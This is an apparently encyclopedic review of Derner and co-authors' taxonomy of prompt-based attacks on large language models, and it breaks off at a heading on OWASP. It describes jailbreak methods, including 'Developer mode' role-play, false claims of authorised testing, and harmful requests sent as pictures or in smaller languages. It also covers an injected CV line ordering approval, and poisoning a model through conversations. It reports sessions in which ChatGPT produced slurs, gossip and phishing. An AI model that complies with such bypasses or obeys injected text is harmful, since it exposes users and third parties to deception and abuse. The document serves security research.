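# "A Security Risk Taxonomy for Large Language Models" by Erik Derner and co-authors

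## Attacks through the prompt, and the authors' first list of ChatGPT risks

"A Security Risk Taxonomy for Large Language Models" classifies the ways an attacker can do harm through the text exchanged between a person and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Erik Derner, Kristina Batistič, Jan Zahálka and Robert Babuška released it as a preprint in November 2023. They published a revised version, *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, in the journal IEEE Access in August 2024. Both versions sort attacks by who suffers them and what the victim loses.

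Derner and Zahálka worked at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Derner researched robotics and the safety of generative AI, and also held a post at ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. Zahálka researched the security of machine learning. Batistič is a cybersecurity specialist and independent researcher in Ljubljana. Babuška is a professor of intelligent control and robotics at Delft University of Technology and has a second affiliation in Prague.

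### Prompts, refusals and ways round them

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. The model answers by predicting what text should come next, one small piece (a token) at a time. In most products, the company that builds the application puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and the application may add documents, emails or web pages for the model to work on. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text.

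Training a language model only to continue text does not teach it to refuse requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. OpenAI (2022) described its method when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series on them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot towards replies with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If trainers rank a polite refusal above a harmful answer, the chatbot learns to refuse.

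A content filter is a separate program that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* introduced one that tests whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. ChatGPT used OpenAI's filter from the start, and the company expected it to miss some bad text and flag some harmless text. OpenAI also admitted that the chatbot would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

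A refusal-trained model either answers in full or declines, depending on how harmful the prompt looks, so anyone who can make a harmful request look harmless gets the full answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a fireworks display. The person may be preparing a holiday show or building a bomb, and the prompt doesn't show which. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to rewarding the model for the safety of what it writes, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 still had the older training.

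A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, divides hand-written jailbreaks into two families. The first sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules. The second puts the request in a form the model can read but its safety training probably did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

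Prompt injection exploits the fact that an LLM receives instructions and data as a single run of text. In common use, the term means text that a model wrongly treats as instructions to follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model approves it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never touched the recruiter's system. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM only predicts the next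 token and has no such separation, and he thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak. But an injection doesn't have to produce anything a safety policy forbids. For example, "Approve this candidate" is an innocent sentence, and the harm comes from who gave the instruction.

### Why the attacker needs so little

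Derner and colleagues use the wider term *prompt-based attack* for any attack that works only by manipulating the prompts or responses passing between a user and a model. These attacks don't change the model, and the attacker doesn't need to know its design, have access to the machines it runs on, or have a copy of its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves).

In a classic attack on an image classifier, an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a picture affects its classification, then search for a change that makes the model label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This takes mathematics and code. A chatbot, however, accepts ordinary language from anyone with an account, so an attacker can try a false excuse, read the reply and try a better one.

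This is truer of jailbreaks than of the other attacks under the heading. Someone who wants to alter another person's prompts on their way to the model must first break into the connection, which is ordinary hacking. Some jailbreaks are technical too. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers can compute them on a model with public weights and then reuse them against a closed one. The skill required also now varies a good deal between models. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and later needed several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), though they still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The research organisation FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers could defeat the safeguards of one openly available model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,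 nearly every time.

### What there is to lose: the CIA triad

Long before chatbots, security specialists described harm using the CIA triad, a set of three properties of information that need protection. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* reproduces standard definitions of these properties.

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the information. A neighbour who opens your bank statement breaches it.
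- **Integrity** means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the information. A fraudster breaches it by altering the account number on a builder's invoice before it reaches you.
- **Availability** means that people can get at the information, reliably and in time. If someone floods a railway's website with junk traffic and you cannot buy a ticket, availability has failed, even though nobody has read or changed anything.

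The triad is useful because it classifies security failures by what went wrong, regardless of how it happened. The same three properties apply to a paper file, a database and a conversation with a chatbot.

### "Beyond the Safeguards"

Six months before the taxonomy, two of its four authors published *Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023), a simpler survey of the security risks of ChatGPT alone. Researchers had already written a good deal about bias, discrimination and the effects of models like ChatGPT on universities, but Derner and Batistič found very little about ChatGPT's security and knew of no publication that focused specifically on it.

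They named six areas of risk and tested most of them by typing prompts into the ChatGPT website, using the version of 13 February 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. They published the exchanges with sensitive details masked.

| Risk area | What it covers | Session printed | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Profiling a company or employee before an attack | The IT systems of a named bank | A request to act as an intelligence researcher |
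| Malicious text | Phishing, disinformation, spam, impersonation | An email about a pay rise | An ordinary request |
| Malicious code | Quick or disguised malware, help for novices | Test code for a known software flaw | A claim of authorised testing |
| Disclosure of personal information | Leaked contact details, recovered training data, gossip about public figures | A politician's private life; the "latest question" asked | "Developer mode"; an ordinary question |
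| Fraudulent services | Fake ChatGPT apps that steal data or install malware | None | – |
| Unethical content | Biased, racist or otherwise offensive text | Slurs on an ethnic group | "Developer mode" |

ChatGPT complied fully with the prompts in two of the sessions. In one, it named five products when asked which IT systems a particular bank used. Derner and Batistič warned that such output still needs fact-checking, and they did not report checking this list, so the session is better evidence that ChatGPT will answer than that its answer would help an attacker. The phishing session is stronger evidence of risk. The prompt asked for an email telling employees about a salary increase, with a spreadsheet attached and a request to enable macros, the small programs that can run inside an Office file. ChatGPT wrote a fluent letter with step-by-step instructions for enabling macros. An attacker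 would only have to attach an infected file. The request was not openly malicious, and a company's own staff might ask for something similar, so it is hard to decide from the wording alone whether to refuse.

In the malicious-code session, the authors asked ChatGPT for code demonstrating a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library for the Java programming language, and it refused. They then said that they were doing authorised testing, and ChatGPT supplied a short program to check whether a system was vulnerable, along with warnings about getting permission. The term "malicious code" overstates what the program does, since defenders run such checks too. But the session does show that one unverifiable sentence about the user's purpose was enough to change ChatGPT's answer.

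The remaining bypasses used role-play. Derner and Batistič described to ChatGPT a "Developer mode" in which it should follow every instruction and ignore its safeguards. They withheld the exact wording to prevent misuse. In this mode, ChatGPT repeated rumours about a well-known politician's affairs, though it hedged and named no one. It also produced derogatory generalisations about an ethnic group, after refusing a question about the same group outside this mode. The effect tended to fade as a conversation grew longer, but reminders to stay in the role could restore it. Even with role-play, they did not get ChatGPT to disclose private personal data. It gave publicly available information about private individuals, some of which it seemed to have made up.

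ChatGPT probably also made up its answer in the oddest session. When asked for the latest question it had received, it replied that the question was about the meaning of life. If that were true, one user would have been reading another's conversation, but the answer is not evidence of a leak. Derner and Batistič thought it was a hallucination, a confident statement that a model has made up, and printed it because a user might well believe it and be alarmed.

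They had no example ChatGPT session for fraudulent services and relied on reports from security news sites and firms about fake ChatGPT apps for Windows and Android.

They described their proposed mitigations briefly and tested none of them. They recommended constant monitoring, user feedback and cooperation with outside researchers. Their technical suggestions were to block keywords in questions or answers, borrow methods used to prevent code injection, use AI to filter AI output, and adapt the tools companies use to stop confidential data from leaving their networks. They also advised users to keep private data out of their conversations.

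David C cautions against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and his central argument is that the cure for database injection does not work for LLMs. Filtering by AI has held up better. Vassilev and colleagues list several such detectors among current defences, but note that attackers can fool the detector too, sometimes with the same text that fools the model. Derner and Batistič warned that a filter strict enough to stop every misuse would also make the chatbot less useful, and that labelling harmful replies for safety training may harm the labellers' mental health.

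The authors acknowledged the work's limits. It covered one version of one product, with the filters in place that month. The experiments were hand-crafted and controlled, and real attackers might behave quite differently. A further limit is that the work shows single sessions and gives no success rates, so readers learn that a bypass was possible but not how often it would work. OpenAI put GPT-4 behind ChatGPT in March 2023, before the survey came out, and the authors had time only for preliminary experiments with it, which gave similar results. They expected OpenAI to block these prompts eventually and other prompts to replace them. The 2024 journal version revisits several of these cases with a newer model, GPT-4o.

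The survey's larger weakness, which its authors did not list, is that it had no rule for sorting risks. Malicious text and malicious code are kinds of output, while information gathering is a purpose. A criminal may gather information to write a phishing email, which belongs under malicious text. Fraudulent services exploit ChatGPT's name and need no contact with the model. Because the categories are based on different criteria, one case can fall under several. The rumours about the politician, for example, are a disclosure of personal information but could as easily go under unethical content.

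Omissions are harder to spot than overlaps in a plain list of names, because the list doesn't show where an entry is missing. The six headings leave out availability, which is part of the CIA triad, because none of them covers an attacker who ties up a model with heavy requests so that other people cannot use it. The hidden line in the CV has no obvious place either. Derner and Batistič could have added a heading for each attack, but they would have had to think of the attack first.

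## The 2023 taxonomy: who is attacked and what is lost

In the 2023 preprint, Derner and colleagues dropped the six headings and classified each attack by its target (the user, the model or a third party) and by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. This makes a grid of nine boxes, and an empty box is a reason to look for an attack that fits it. The preprint also includes an attack the earlier survey missed, tying up a model with heavy requests, which targets the model's availability.

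### Scope and design criteria

The taxonomy covers only the user–model communication pipeline, which carries prompts to the model and responses back to the user. It assumes a black-box setting, where the attacker has little or no inside knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. The authors exclude attacks on the computers that host the model, direct edits to the model, and training backdoors, where someone tampers with the training so that a chosen trigger later causes bad behaviour. They meant their categories to complement the existing catalogue of cyber-attacks.

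The taxonomy's scope is a little untidy. It excludes breaking into the model's server but includes breaking into the connection to that server, although both are ordinary hacking. Attacks on the connection count because the harm comes through the prompts and responses, which the intruder can read or change.

Derner and colleagues set three criteria for their categories. The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no attack belongs to more than one. They should also cover every relevant attack and be intuitive. CTOvision's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, a review of a 1998 work on describing security incidents, also lists mutual exclusivity as a mark of a good taxonomy.

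The authors modelled their work on *An Analysis of Cyber Security Attack Taxonomies* by Derbyshire, Green and colleagues (2018), which assessed seven older taxonomies against criteria drawn from earlier writing on the subject and applied each one to data on past attacks against industrial control systems. The 2023 preprint has similar criteria, but no comparable test on a body of past attacks. The closest it comes is a handful of examples, mostly the ChatGPT sessions from the earlier survey, which the authors sorted into the new categories.

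### The attacks

| Target | Attack | Property harmed | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Prompt blocking | Availability | The attacker intercepts the user's prompt and discards it |
| User | Prompt tampering | Integrity | The attacker changes the prompt before it reaches the model |
| User | Prompt bloating | Availability | The attacker adds requests to the prompt, so that the response is far too long |
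| User | Response blocking | Availability | The attacker stops the response on its way back |
| User | Response tampering | Integrity | The attacker cuts, adds to or rewords the response |
| User | Eavesdropping | Confidentiality | The attacker reads the prompts and responses |
| Model | Model manipulation | Integrity | Prompts get the model to do things it was not intended for |
| Model | Intensive prompts | Availability | Demanding requests tie up the model |
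| Model | Model stealing | Confidentiality | The attacker queries the model and uses the answers to copy it |
| Model | Membership inference: protected information | Confidentiality | The attacker coaxes out information that the model has orders or training to withhold |
| Model | Membership inference: unprotected information | Confidentiality | The attacker coaxes out sensitive information that nobody thought to protect |
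| Third party | Malicious text: disinformation | Any of the three | The model writes false stories for the attacker to spread |
| Third party | Malicious text: offensive content | Any of the three | The model writes hate speech or defamation in bulk |
| Third party | Malicious text: phishing | Any of the three | The model imitates a trusted organisation's emails |
| Third party | Malicious text: spam | Any of the three | The model turns out unwanted messages in huge numbers |
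| Third party | Malicious code | Any of the three | The model writes harmful programs or helps a novice to do so |
| Third party | Evading detection | Any of the three | The model words a text so that it gets past a filter or exploits a system that reads it |

All six attacks on the user require an attacker positioned between the user and the model, who either intercepts network traffic or runs a fake service that forwards questions to a real model. A small change to a request or response can then do a lot of harm. Derner and colleagues imagine a lawyer who asks for relevant precedents. The attacker changes the request to ask for fictional cases, and the lawyer relies on made-up cases that the original request might never have produced. An altered response could also lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

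Blocking and tampering each appear twice, once for the prompt and once for the response. Bloating appears only for the prompt, although an attacker who can rewrite responses could also pad them. That would presumably count as response tampering, which harms integrity. Yet the user would face the same excess text as in prompt bloating, which the authors classify as harming availability.

Attacks on the model don't require an intermediary. Model manipulation (called prompt injection in the 2024 journal version) is fairly easy to carry out, especially in a long session where the attacker can proceed in small steps. Model stealing takes more patience, but the authors note that newer methods need fewer and fewer queries.

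The name "membership inference" is misleading here, and "information gathering" would have been a better name for the whole category. Membership inference usually means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital has trained a model on its patients' files, for example, learning that someone's file was among them reveals that the person was a patient. Derner and colleagues use the term for almost any gathering of information through a model. One of their examples is an attempt by other researchers to recover email addresses from ChatGPT, which worked for addresses that occur frequently. This is training-data extraction, which is closely related to membership inference. Another example is the session in which ChatGPT listed a bank's IT systems. The reply described that information as publicly available, and the attacker was not trying to find out what was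 in the training data.

The property column doesn't distinguish between attacks on third parties, because the property harmed depends on what the attacker does after the model produces its output. When a model writes a phishing email, nobody has lost anything yet. If the recipient falls for it, the attacker may copy the company's files, alter them or lock them, and each of these harms a different property. The taxonomy therefore classifies these attacks only by who is attacked, which leaves a list of outputs much like the earlier one.

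### Where the six earlier risks went

The taxonomy classifies malicious text, malicious code and unethical content, all from Derner and Batistič's list, as attacks on third parties. Impersonation no longer has a separate entry under malicious text, though phishing still involves it. In the earlier list, evading detection came under malicious code and meant reworking a program until antivirus software no longer recognised it. It is now a separate category and mainly concerns text. It also includes messages that exploit a flaw in the system that reads them, so it is the closest fit for the hidden line in the CV, although the candidate could write that line without a model.

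The 2023 taxonomy moves information gathering to attacks on the model, under membership inference. It also splits disclosure of personal information between two categories, putting the recovery of personal details from training data under membership inference and the "Developer mode" gossip about a politician under model manipulation.

The taxonomy now treats fraudulent services as an example of eavesdropping on the user instead of a separate category. This fits a fake app that relays conversations to a real chatbot and keeps a copy, but it fits less well when an app only collects credit card numbers, since there may be no model behind it to eavesdrop on. Some of the fakes also install malware, which the authors call a classic cyber-attack.

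### Jailbreaks and the kill chain

Jailbreaking has no category of its own because it is a method used in several of these attacks. An attacker may jailbreak a model to get hate speech, malicious code or protected information, which belong to three different categories with two targets. Other attacks, such as the email about a pay rise, need no jailbreak.

This arrangement makes sense for a company that wants to know what it stands to lose. It is less convenient for a developer, who has to fix the jailbreak itself and would need to check several categories to see what one successful bypass makes possible. Model manipulation is the closest thing to a single category for jailbreaks, but it also includes getting a model to do harmless things that its operator didn't intend.

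The authors deal with combined attacks through an idea from cybersecurity, the *kill chain*. This is a sequence of attacks that together achieve something no single one of them could. Their example has three steps:

1. The attacker manipulates a model into giving up sensitive information about key people in a company.
2. The attacker asks a model to write a phishing email tailored to one of those people.
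3. The email works, and the attacker gets into the company's systems.

The first step is an attack on the model and the second is an attack on a third party. The third is an ordinary break-in, which the taxonomy leaves to older classifications. The example shows why Derner and colleagues wanted their categories to fit alongside those classifications, since a real attacker has no reason to use only the attacks that one of them covers. The company can do little about the early steps because it doesn't run the model and may never learn that anyone questioned the model. It can, however, train its staff to recognise phishing and limit what an intruder can reach with one stolen password.

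### Are the categories mutually exclusive?

Judged by its result, the first step of the chain belongs under membership inference, because the attacker obtains sensitive information, which is a breach of confidentiality. Derner and his co-authors instead label it model manipulation, an attack on integrity.

In the ChatGPT sessions about the bank's IT systems and the politician's private life, the attacker gave ChatGPT a role to draw out information about a person or organization outside the conversation. Derner and colleagues classify the bank session as membership inference and the politician session as model manipulation. They seem to have classified the first by what the attacker obtained and the second by the method used. The politician is neither the user nor the model, and he would suffer the damage to reputation and privacy that they mention, so his session could reasonably be classified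 as an attack on a third party.

Another problem is that an attack can fit several categories when it adds text to someone else's prompt. Suppose an attacker inserts an instruction to recommend a certain investment. This is prompt tampering because the user gets biased advice, and it is also model manipulation because the model does something its operator never intended. If the added text asks for a hundred pages on the subject, the attack becomes prompt bloating, and if the attacker does this to enough users at once, the extra work may tie up the model as intensive prompts would. The wording and method hardly change between these cases, but the label depends on whose loss one considers, and one attack can cause several losses.

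"The model" is an odd victim to name, because the harm falls on others. Intensive prompts that tie up a chatbot keep its other users from accessing it, and stealing a model harms the company that built it.

The authors could use the kill chain to partly defend the taxonomy, by treating an attack with two labels as two attacks in a row. On this view, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get slurs first manipulates the model and then generates offensive content. This resolves many overlaps between the model and third parties, but not the leak of sensitive information, where a single exchange harms both integrity and confidentiality.

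It seems fairer to treat the categories as labels, allow an attack to carry more than one, and drop the claim that they are mutually exclusive. A tie-break rule might have helped keep them separate, but filing every attack under the party that suffers the final loss, for instance, would move most of the attacks on the model to other categories, because the model itself has so little to lose.

### Parker's objection to the triad

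Derner and colleagues cite a 2010 article by the security researcher Donn Parker as their source for the CIA triad. The article is titled *Our Excessively Simplistic Information Security Model and How to Fix It*, and the model it criticizes is the triad. Citing a critic for a definition is acceptable, but they use the triad without addressing Parker's criticism, which bears on their categories.

Parker had been making this case since 1991. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (1995), he calls the triad "dangerously oversimplified" and adds three properties, each with an example of a loss that the original three do not cover.

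- **Authenticity** means that information is genuine and conforms to reality. A distributor breached it by putting a well-known publisher's name on an obscure publisher's book.
- **Utility** means that information is fit for its purpose. If someone encrypts the only copy of a file and loses the key, the file is still there, but nobody can use it.
- **Possession** means holding and controlling information. Burglars who steal every copy of a company's tapes and demand a ransom have taken possession of the data, even if they never read it.

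Parker tested whether the six properties were mutually exclusive. He described six losses based on real cases and argued that each breached exactly one property. He allowed one overlap, since anyone who breaches confidentiality also ends the owner's *exclusive* possession of the information. In a later handbook chapter, *Toward a New Framework for Information Security*, he calls the triad inadequate for describing what security practitioners do.

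Phishing fits authenticity well. Buyers of the mislabelled book got a complete and readable text, but it did not come from the publisher named on it. Similarly, the email about the pay rise lacks only a genuine sender. If the taxonomy included authenticity, it could replace "any of the three" with a definite answer about what the email itself violates, whatever the attacker goes on to steal. Disinformation also fits under authenticity.

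Mild prompt bloating fits utility because the user receives the answer but has to search for it in a long response. If the response is too long to process at all, it fits better under availability, which Parker paired with utility.

The clearest gain is in model stealing. The owner of a stolen model still has it and can sell access to it, but is no longer the only one who can. Parker made the same point about pirated software, where confidentiality is rarely the issue and the owner loses control over who uses the program.

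Offensive content fits none of the six properties on Parker's list. Hate speech can be complete, genuine, readable and in its author's possession, and still hurt people. Both Parker's list and the triad describe what can go wrong with information, but some of the things Derner and colleagues call security risks are harms to people, which a longer list of information properties won't capture.

In *Possession*, a master's thesis in favour of one of Parker's additions, Otto (2025) makes the related complaint that security models often neglect human behaviour, although phishing and impersonation are among the main causes of break-ins even at well-secured organisations. But Otto also describes the triad as the most widely used model in the field, which is probably the best argument for keeping it. The taxonomy's intended readers include policymakers and ordinary users as well as researchers. Fewer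 of them would know the terms for six properties, which would also double the size of the grid and create new borderline cases.

### The case for sorting by target

Derner and colleagues consider classifying attacks by target more useful than classifying them by the triad. The triad gives policymakers, security experts and scientists a general view of what needs protection. Classifying by target lets each party find the risks that concern it. A law firm using a chatbot can go straight to the six attacks on users, while the company that runs the chatbot can start with the attacks on the model.

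The targets also need different defences. Good access control helps against an attacker who wants to read or change a user's messages. It helps much less against someone who manipulates the model, because that person may be a registered customer using the ordinary chat window. The operator then has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the authors remark that this essentially requires an AI to judge an AI's input. Third parties are even harder to protect, because the harm happens outside the system and they have no account to secure.

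This is a good argument even though the categories overlap. A law firm can use a list of threats to its conversations even if some of them also appear on the chatbot company's list. The argument is weakest for people whose personal details a model has picked up in training. They may never have used a chatbot and would naturally look for their risk among the attacks on third parties, but the taxonomy lists it among the attacks on the model.

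## The 2024 revision and the authors' tests

Derner and colleagues submitted the revised paper to IEEE Access on 29 June 2024, seven months after the preprint, and the journal published it on 26 August. The revision keeps the three targets and the CIA triad. It narrows the claim about what the taxonomy covers, renames two attacks on the model, adds another called data poisoning, and includes a new set of ChatGPT sessions.

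### A narrower claim and two new names

The 2023 title referred to LLMs in general, although the taxonomy covered only prompts and responses from the start. The 2024 title includes "Prompt-Based Interaction", which fits the contents better. The journal version also introduces the term *prompt security*, meaning the protection of LLMs and their users from prompt-based attacks. The 2023 preprint used only the term *security*, defined as protection from attacks by malicious actors.

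The authors cut back their claim to novelty in the same way. In 2023 they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically covered the security risks of LLMs. In 2024 they say this only about prompt security. The larger claim would have been hard to defend by then, and the journal version itself cites two newer works, by Charfeddine and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, that deal with jailbreaks and attacks on third parties. It also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues with a fairly reassuring result: programmers who had help from an LLM introduced only 10% more security flaws into C code than a control group did. (That experiment concerns accidental flaws, so it has little bearing on the malicious code in the taxonomy.)

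In the journal version, Derner and co-authors renamed "model stealing" to "model extraction", which changes nothing of substance. They also renamed "model manipulation" to "prompt injection", which is more likely to confuse readers. They use the term for any prompt that makes a model do what it was not intended to do, which is much broader than the common meaning. Their discussion section still refers to model manipulation, which is no longer one of the categories.

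### Data poisoning through conversations

Companies that run chatbots may train later models on their users' conversations. The 2024 journal version uses the term "data poisoning" for an attack in which someone holds deliberately misleading conversations with a chatbot, hoping the provider will train on them. Suppose an attacker opens many accounts and repeatedly tells a chatbot the wrong safe dose for a drug. If the provider trains on those conversations without catching the falsehood, a later model may repeat it to other users.

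The attack's success depends on whether the provider uses the conversations at all, whether it filters them, and how many it would take to shift the model, none of which the attacker can see. Derner and colleagues print no session for this attack, and a chat session could hardly show it, because the damage would appear only after another round of training. The nearest evidence they cite is BadGPT, a backdoor attack by Shi and colleagues on the stage of training that uses human feedback. BadGPT does not work through ordinary conversations, and Shi and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

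The text doesn't specify which property of the triad is harmed by data poisoning. Integrity is the natural choice, since the attacker corrupts the model's later output.

The attack is harder to fit into the paper's own scope. The journal version describes prompt-based attacks as leaving the LLM intact, but data poisoning succeeds only if the model changes. The authors could reply that the attacker sends nothing but prompts and that the provider makes the change. That reading seems reasonable, but it blurs the paper's exclusion of training backdoors. An attacker might use poisoned conversations to plant a backdoor, by teaching the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase comes up. Those conversations would then count both as a prompt-based attack, which the taxonomy covers, and as a training backdoor, which it excludes.

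The category is arguably still worth having, because it covers a route that any registered user can try and that the 2023 preprint had no place for.

### Six sessions with GPT-4o

The appendix to the journal version contains six sessions with ChatGPT running the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Four of them revisit subjects from the 2023 preprint, whose sessions used GPT-3.5.

| Session | GPT-3.5 (February 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
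|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after someone adds text to the prompt | – | Yes |
| Answer buried in clutter | – | Yes |
| A bank's IT systems | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip about a politician | Yes | Yes |
| Log4j test code | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing email | Yes | Yes |
| Slurs on an ethnic group | Yes | – |

The two new sessions illustrate attacks on the user, for which the preprint had only news reports of fake apps. In the prompt tampering session, extra text in the prompt leads ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. In the prompt bloating session, extra text makes it surround the answer with so much irrelevant material that the user would struggle to find it.

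The authors typed the altered prompts themselves and didn't intercept any traffic, so the sessions show only what happens once an attacker is already in a position to alter prompts. They also don't reveal much of a fault in GPT-4o. A model that gives a cluttered answer when the prompt requests one is following instructions, and it can't detect that the user wrote only part of the prompt, so a better-behaved model would make little difference.

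In the bank session, ChatGPT again listed IT systems that a particular bank supposedly used. The authors did not trace the list to the training data. The model may have learned it from a document about that bank, or it may have named products that banks commonly buy, so the session is very weak evidence of membership inference.

ChatGPT also passed on gossip about a politician. This is better evidence, because a false rumour can damage a reputation as easily as a true one. However, a reply to one user damages nobody until that user spreads it.

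In the Log4j session, ChatGPT refused at first but later supplied test code, as it had in 2023. In the last session, it again wrote a phishing email.

### Do the risks "still manifest"?

Derner and colleagues conclude that the risks they had found with GPT-3.5 "still manifest" in GPT-4o. Taken literally, this claim needs only one example per risk, which the four repeated sessions provide. The appendix includes no repeat of the session in which ChatGPT produced slurs, so it does not show whether GPT-4o would have done the same.

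The sessions don't show whether the newer model was safer, because, like those of 2023, they come without success rates. Even if each printed session was the authors' only attempt, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they tried several times and printed the attempt that worked, it rules out even less.

The choice of tasks also partly explains why GPT-4o still complied. The business email and the Log4j test both have honest uses, so GPT-4o might have written them even if OpenAI had made it far better at refusing dangerous requests. To learn whether safeguards had improved, the authors would have needed to run the same large set of prompts on both models, with several attempts at each prompt.

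### Counting: *Beyond Words*

Two of the four authors did much of this a year later while studying a different question. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested whether the safeguards of models that accept both pictures and text are easier to bypass when a harmful request is given as a picture or in a language other than English.

They took their requests from AttaQ, a public collection of 1,402 prompts for safety testing, which covers seven kinds of harm, among them deception, violence and the disclosure of personal information. From each kind they drew 20 prompts at random, which made a set of 140, and they repeated the draw to get three sets. They used machine translation to put the English prompts into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian, and checked a sample of the results. Each request then went to the model in four ways:

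- as plain text;
- as plain text, with a jailbreak in the system prompt;
- as a picture of the text, in black letters on white;
- as the same picture, with the jailbreak in the system prompt.

Testing three models produced 11,760 conversations per set and 35,280 in all. GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply was harmful and whether it was an explicit refusal. The authors inspected some of these judgments and found them accurate overall.

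The following table gives the average percentage of harmful replies without the jailbreak, first for plain text and then for the picture.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
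| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

Pictures raised the rate of harmful replies in 19 of the 21 combinations. The effect is most striking in GPT-4.1 mini, which almost never gave a harmful reply to plain text in any of the seven languages. Derner and Batistič attribute this to safety training that has not carried over properly to pictures, especially in languages with little training data.

There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout was less likely to give a harmful reply in English when the request was a picture, and it refused more often (84%, up from 74%). GPT-4.1 mini did worse in German than in Czech, even though German has plenty of training data. Valencian has very little, but Llama 4 Scout did hardly worse in it than in Spanish. The amount of training data is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

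The jailbreak did not reliably raise the rate. It raised Llama 4 Scout's rate for English text from 11% to 21%, but when GPT-4.1 mini received pictures, it lowered the rate in six languages and made no difference in Slovenian. The authors suggest that the jailbreak may sometimes trigger the model's safeguards. An ordinary chatbot user could not have used it in this form, because it was placed in the system prompt, which the application's developer controls.

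A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful replies. For Slovenian pictures, GPT-4.1 mini refused 54% of requests, down from 79% for text, and gave harmful replies to 21%. At least a quarter of the replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. Some may have been harmless answers, and in others the model may have misunderstood the request. Clumsy translation could have raised or lowered these figures, as the authors acknowledge. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, could have done the same, particularly if it is less accurate in Slovenian than in English. The authors would like to see human judges and several AI judges compared. They ran no statistical tests of the differences between languages or between text and pictures, but the three sets of prompts gave broadly similar results, so the main pattern probably does not depend on which prompts they drew.

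This is much stronger evidence than the six sessions because it measures frequency, but it doesn't settle whether the risks in the taxonomy persist. Derner and Batistič tested neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4o as a target. Every conversation consisted of one request and one reply, whereas the Log4j case depended on what happened after a refusal. They also didn't attempt anything like tampering with another person's messages. The low figures for English text suggest that a blunt harmful request usually failed by 2025, so an attacker needed either a disguise or a request that looked innocent.

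Derner and co-authors propose several defences but did not test them: software that reads the text in a picture and passes it to an ordinary content filter, training models to refuse harmful requests in any form, better safeguards for smaller languages, and human review of suspicious cases.

### Later work, and what filters change

Derner now co-leads work on the security and safety of multimodal models in a project called ELLIOT, according to his ELLIS Alicante profile. In February 2026, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver reported in Nature Communications that large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can autonomously jailbreak other models. *Polarity Blindness in LLM Safety*, a preprint of October 2026 by Miguel Lozano, Derner, Pérez-Ortiz and Oliver, examines negation, the replacement of words by their opposites, and adversarial framing. Adding "not" or replacing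 a word with its opposite can reverse the meaning of a request while leaving nearly all of its words in place, so it is an obvious thing to try on a safeguard.

Tests of a model alone may make attacks look more practical than they are. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added filters before and after the model and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tried. Without filters, one technique produced harmful text from Mistral-7B 99% of the time, but on average only 4% of its attempts got past the filters. These were all text attacks, and a text-only filter would miss a request inside a picture.

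## Comparison with the OWASP Top 10 and later taxonomies, and reception

Companies usually build a language model into a larger application that includes filters, databases and other software. The best-known list of security risks for such applications is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that writes guidance for software developers. In the 2024 journal version, Derner and colleagues count the list among the most important recent publications on LLM security and cite it for five of their six attacks on the user.

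### How OWASP ranks the risks

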